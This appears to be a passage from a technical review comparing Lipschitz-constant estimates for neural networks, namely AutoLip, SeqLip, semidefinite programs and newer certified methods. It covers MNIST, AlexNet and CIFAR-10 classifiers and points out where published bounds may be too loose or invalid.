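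Grid search is also impossible with 784 inputs, so the paper uses simulated annealing to find a lower bound. This random search sometimes accepts a worse point to escape local maxima.

| Layers | AutoLip | Greedy SeqLip | Annealing | Total gain | Gain per activation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 2.0 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 2.4 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 3.3 | 1.22 |
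| 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 | 5.4 | 1.21 |

The gain per activation layer is again below 1.3, and it may be overstated, because the greedy search and the truncation can only lower the SeqLip value.

At ten layers, Greedy SeqLip is about 7,600 times the annealing value. Annealing can miss the steepest region by a wide margin, so this ratio doesn't measure SeqLip's error. On the small ten-layer network, annealing found only 5.77, which is a third of the grid-search value and less than the largest value at the data points. The measurements therefore show only that the true constant of the ten-layer digit classifier is between 108 and 4.5 million, and Greedy SeqLip cannot narrow that range with certainty.

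The practical value of the gain depends on the network's depth. For an input with a margin of 10, the four-layer network's certified radius is 0.04 with AutoLip and would be 0.08 if the Greedy SeqLip value were a valid bound. For the ten-layer network, the SeqLip value would give a radius of 0.000009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, changing one pixel by one step is a perturbation of length 0.004, so the ten-layer certificate would cover no possible change to a stored image.

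### AlexNet

For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux obtained 36.2 million with AutoLip and 5.45 million with Greedy SeqLip, again with 200 singular values per layer. The gain is a factor of 6.6, or 1.31 for each of the seven activation layers, the highest of all their trained networks. They give no lower bound for AlexNet, so the estimates could be close to the true constant or far above it.

The layer norms that Szegedy and colleagues published for AlexNet multiply to about 793,000, a factor of 46 below the product that Scaman and Virmaux computed. They attribute the difference to the two networks having different weights. It is much larger than SeqLip's improvement over AutoLip on either AlexNet or the digit classifiers.

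Even the AutoLip value may be too low to serve as a guarantee. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, mention AlexNet as a network whose max-pooling windows overlap. The windows are three pixels wide and two pixels apart, so one pixel can belong to four of them. Changing it can change four outputs by the same amount, which gives the pooling layer a Lipschitz constant of √4 = 2. If Scaman and Virmaux used their constant of 1 for AlexNet's three pooling layers, a safe bound would have to be eight times larger, about 290 million. Their paper also doesn't explain how SeqLip handles pooling between two linear layers. Max-pooling can copy one coordinate to several outputs, which a diagonal mask cannot do.

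### The reviewers' objections

The conference reviewers of Scaman and Virmaux's paper recommended accepting it, but two criticized the experiments. One asked for many more models and wrote that SeqLip gains about one order of magnitude, while AutoLip is probably too pessimistic by much more than that. The ten-layer results support this, since SeqLip improves on AutoLip's estimate by a factor of 7.8, while that estimate is too high by a factor of more than 1,000.

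Another reviewer found the input dimension of the small networks too low, the convolutional networks not deep enough, and the AlexNet value still too large. The reviewer also noted that the paper claimed a 10-fold improvement in its conclusion but showed at most a 6-fold improvement in its experiments; the published version claims an 8-fold improvement.

The only comparison with a nearly exact constant uses networks with two inputs, which is the main obstacle to judging tightness. Most combinations of masks are impossible in those networks, but SeqLip allows them all, so it could overestimate the constant by a quite different amount in a network with hundreds of inputs. The published table also has only one row per depth, with no repeated training runs, so the higher gain at ten layers could be specific to that network.

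The remaining reviewer asked whether real data comes near the worst case. Both tables include a lower bound labelled "Dataset", presumably the largest Jacobian norm at the data points. For the small networks, this bound reaches 59% to 95% of the grid-search value, so the data comes fairly close to the worst case. For the digit classifiers, annealing found points where the network is 1.3 to 2.8 times as steep as at any point in the dataset. The true ratio may be larger, since annealing probably missed the steepest points.

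### A semidefinite bound on the same networks

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues compared SeqLip with their semidefinite program on fully connected networks with five hidden layers, which classified MNIST digits with over 97% accuracy. The version of the program with one multiplier per neuron gave tighter bounds than both SeqLip and the method of Combettes and Pesquet. The values appear only in a plot, so it is hard to say exactly how much tighter the bounds were.

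The comparison does not use their variant with multipliers for pairs of neurons, which later turned out to be invalid. SeqLip's greedy search does not weaken the result either, because exact SeqLip would have been at least as loose.

The semidefinite program can be tighter than exact SeqLip only on networks with more than one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, exact SeqLip equals the free-mask bound, which the program can never go below. With more layers, SeqLip multiplies maxima computed separately, while a single program for the whole network accounts for how the layers interact.

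An earlier example makes the difference visible. For the matrices (1, 0)ᵀ, the two-by-two identity and (0, 1), exact SeqLip gives 1, although the true constant is 0. The semidefinite program gives 0. To verify this, let a and b be the outputs of the second neuron in the two hidden layers, and give these neurons the multipliers ½ and 1 and all other neurons 0. The left side of the program's condition is then

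b² + a(0 − a) + 2b(a − b) = −(a − b)²,

which is never positive, so ρ = 0 satisfies the condition.

### Why the "naive lower bound" can fail

Fazlyab and colleagues also plotted what they call the naive lower bound, the norm of the product M_K ⋯ M_1. They concluded that the true Lipschitz constants of their networks are very close to this bound. That conclusion needs more evidence for a ReLU network.

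The plain product is the Jacobian at an input that turns every neuron on. If such an input exists, the norm of the plain product is a lower bound on L(f). In a network with five hidden layers, one input would have to turn on every neuron in all five. If no such input exists, the true constant can be smaller than this norm, as in the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where the plain product is 2 but the true constant is 1.

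What always holds is

norm of the plain product ≤ free-mask bound ≤ semidefinite bound.

If the two outer values are nearly equal, the free-mask bound between them must be close to both. The semidefinite program is then almost as tight as a bound can be when it uses only the weight matrices and not the offsets. But L(f) may still be well below all three values. For example, all three equal 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose true Lipschitz constant is 1.

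The same caution applies to reading SeqLip's error from such a plot. The gap from SeqLip down to the plain product's norm is at least as large as the gap between SeqLip and the free-mask bound, but it can be larger or smaller than the gap between SeqLip and L(f).

### Newer certified methods

Since 2019, most work on certified bounds in the Euclidean norm has aimed to make semidefinite programs faster or replace them with formulas. These bounds are usually compared with the product of the layer norms. The improvement over this baseline varies enormously between networks, so a gain on one network cannot be compared with SeqLip's gain on another.

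Pauli and colleagues split the large semidefinite program into one smaller condition per layer and proved that, for fully connected networks, the split does not loosen the bound. They trained their test networks with weight decay to keep the Lipschitz constants reasonably low.

| Network | Empirical lower bound | Semidefinite bound | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected residual network, MNIST | 13.3 | 13.6 | 26.0 |
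| Convolutional residual network, MNIST | 15.3 | 101.4 | 343.1 |

On the fully connected network, the upper bound is within 3% of the lower bound, so the true constant is known almost exactly. On the convolutional network, the upper bound is 3.4 times lower than the product but still 6.6 times the lower bound. Part of that gap may arise because the method treats images as infinite grids to keep the conditions small.

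Their largest network, with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The full semidefinite program ran out of memory. Applying it to pieces of the network and multiplying the resulting bounds gave 1,273 after about seven and a half hours, compared with 2,057 for the product of layer norms. LipLT, which is based on a different reformulation, gave 787. The difference shows how much tightness a semidefinite method can lose when memory limits force it to multiply separate bounds, as SeqLip always does.

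Some published gains over the product are much larger. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (Sulehman and Mu, 2024) divides a convolutional network into small blocks, bounds each with the semidefinite program and combines the results. It reports a bound of 65.84 for an MNIST classifier, where the product is 91.31. For a deeper CIFAR-10 classifier, the bound is 1.48 million and the product is 373 million, a factor of about 250.

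However, their rule for combining blocks can give too low a value. It takes the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the block constants, which is valid if the blocks have separate inputs, but neighbouring blocks of a convolution share pixels. For example, the kernel (1, 1) applied to three pixels produces the outputs x_1 + x_2 and x_2 + x_3. Each output alone has constant √2, so the rule gives (4 + 4)^(1/4) ≈ 1.68, but the true constant is √3 ≈ 1.73.

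The square root of the sum of squares is always a valid upper bound and equals 2 in this example. For four equal blocks, it is √2 times the value from the rule of Sulehman and Mu. Correcting by that factor once would raise 65.84 to 93.1, slightly above the product of norms, so the gain on the MNIST network is in doubt. The gain on the CIFAR-10 network is probably too large for such a correction to eliminate.

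Other recent comparisons mix the quality of a bound with the effects of training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) reports that its method tightens the bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58. But the two figures come from networks trained with different methods, and the paper's own certificate is again a product of one number per layer. The lower figure therefore reflects a network with smaller layer norms and does not show how closely the method bounds a given network. The method also checks each layer's norm only on a random subspace, which can miss the direction that the layer stretches most.

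Formulas that need no semidefinite solver are improving in small steps. Syed and Hu tested theirs on MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer. The best formula lowered the bounds from an earlier fast method by 3% to 8%, for example from 18.79 to 17.32 at 100 neurons per layer. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, it lowered the bound by 9%. Syed and Hu do not list the product of layer norms for these networks, so their results do not show the total gain over AutoLip.

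### Recent tests of SeqLip

In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) included SeqLip among the 13 algorithms they compared on 20 randomly generated ReLU networks. The networks had five inputs, two outputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, and each algorithm had ten minutes per network. With 40 neurons per layer, SeqLip produced no result even for the five-layer network. They report that with 20 layers it "breaks down at width 10". They therefore left it out of their tests on larger networks.

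Exhaustive search would be expected to fail here, since 40 neurons allow about 10¹² masks per factor. The greedy version would have scaled much further, but it only gives an estimate, and the comparison was otherwise mainly about guaranteed bounds. The test therefore confirms the limits of exact SeqLip but adds no evidence about how tight either version is on large networks.

Their own methods compute certified local bounds, which can be far below any global bound. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms was about 3 · 10¹⁰, while the Jacobian's norm at the chosen input was 0.0015. Their most accurate local bound dropped sharply once the region around that input shrank to a radius of 1/25, and approached the Jacobian's norm as the region shrank further. Much of the difference between the product and these local values may come from restricting the inputs, so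 it does not measure how loose the product is as a global bound.

The other recent papers use SeqLip mainly as background. Sulehman and Mu describe it as a brute-force method that becomes impractical for larger networks, but do not test it. Syed and Hu, like ul Abdeen and colleagues, cite the 2018 paper only for its proof that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues gives no measurements on trained networks in its section on SeqLip.
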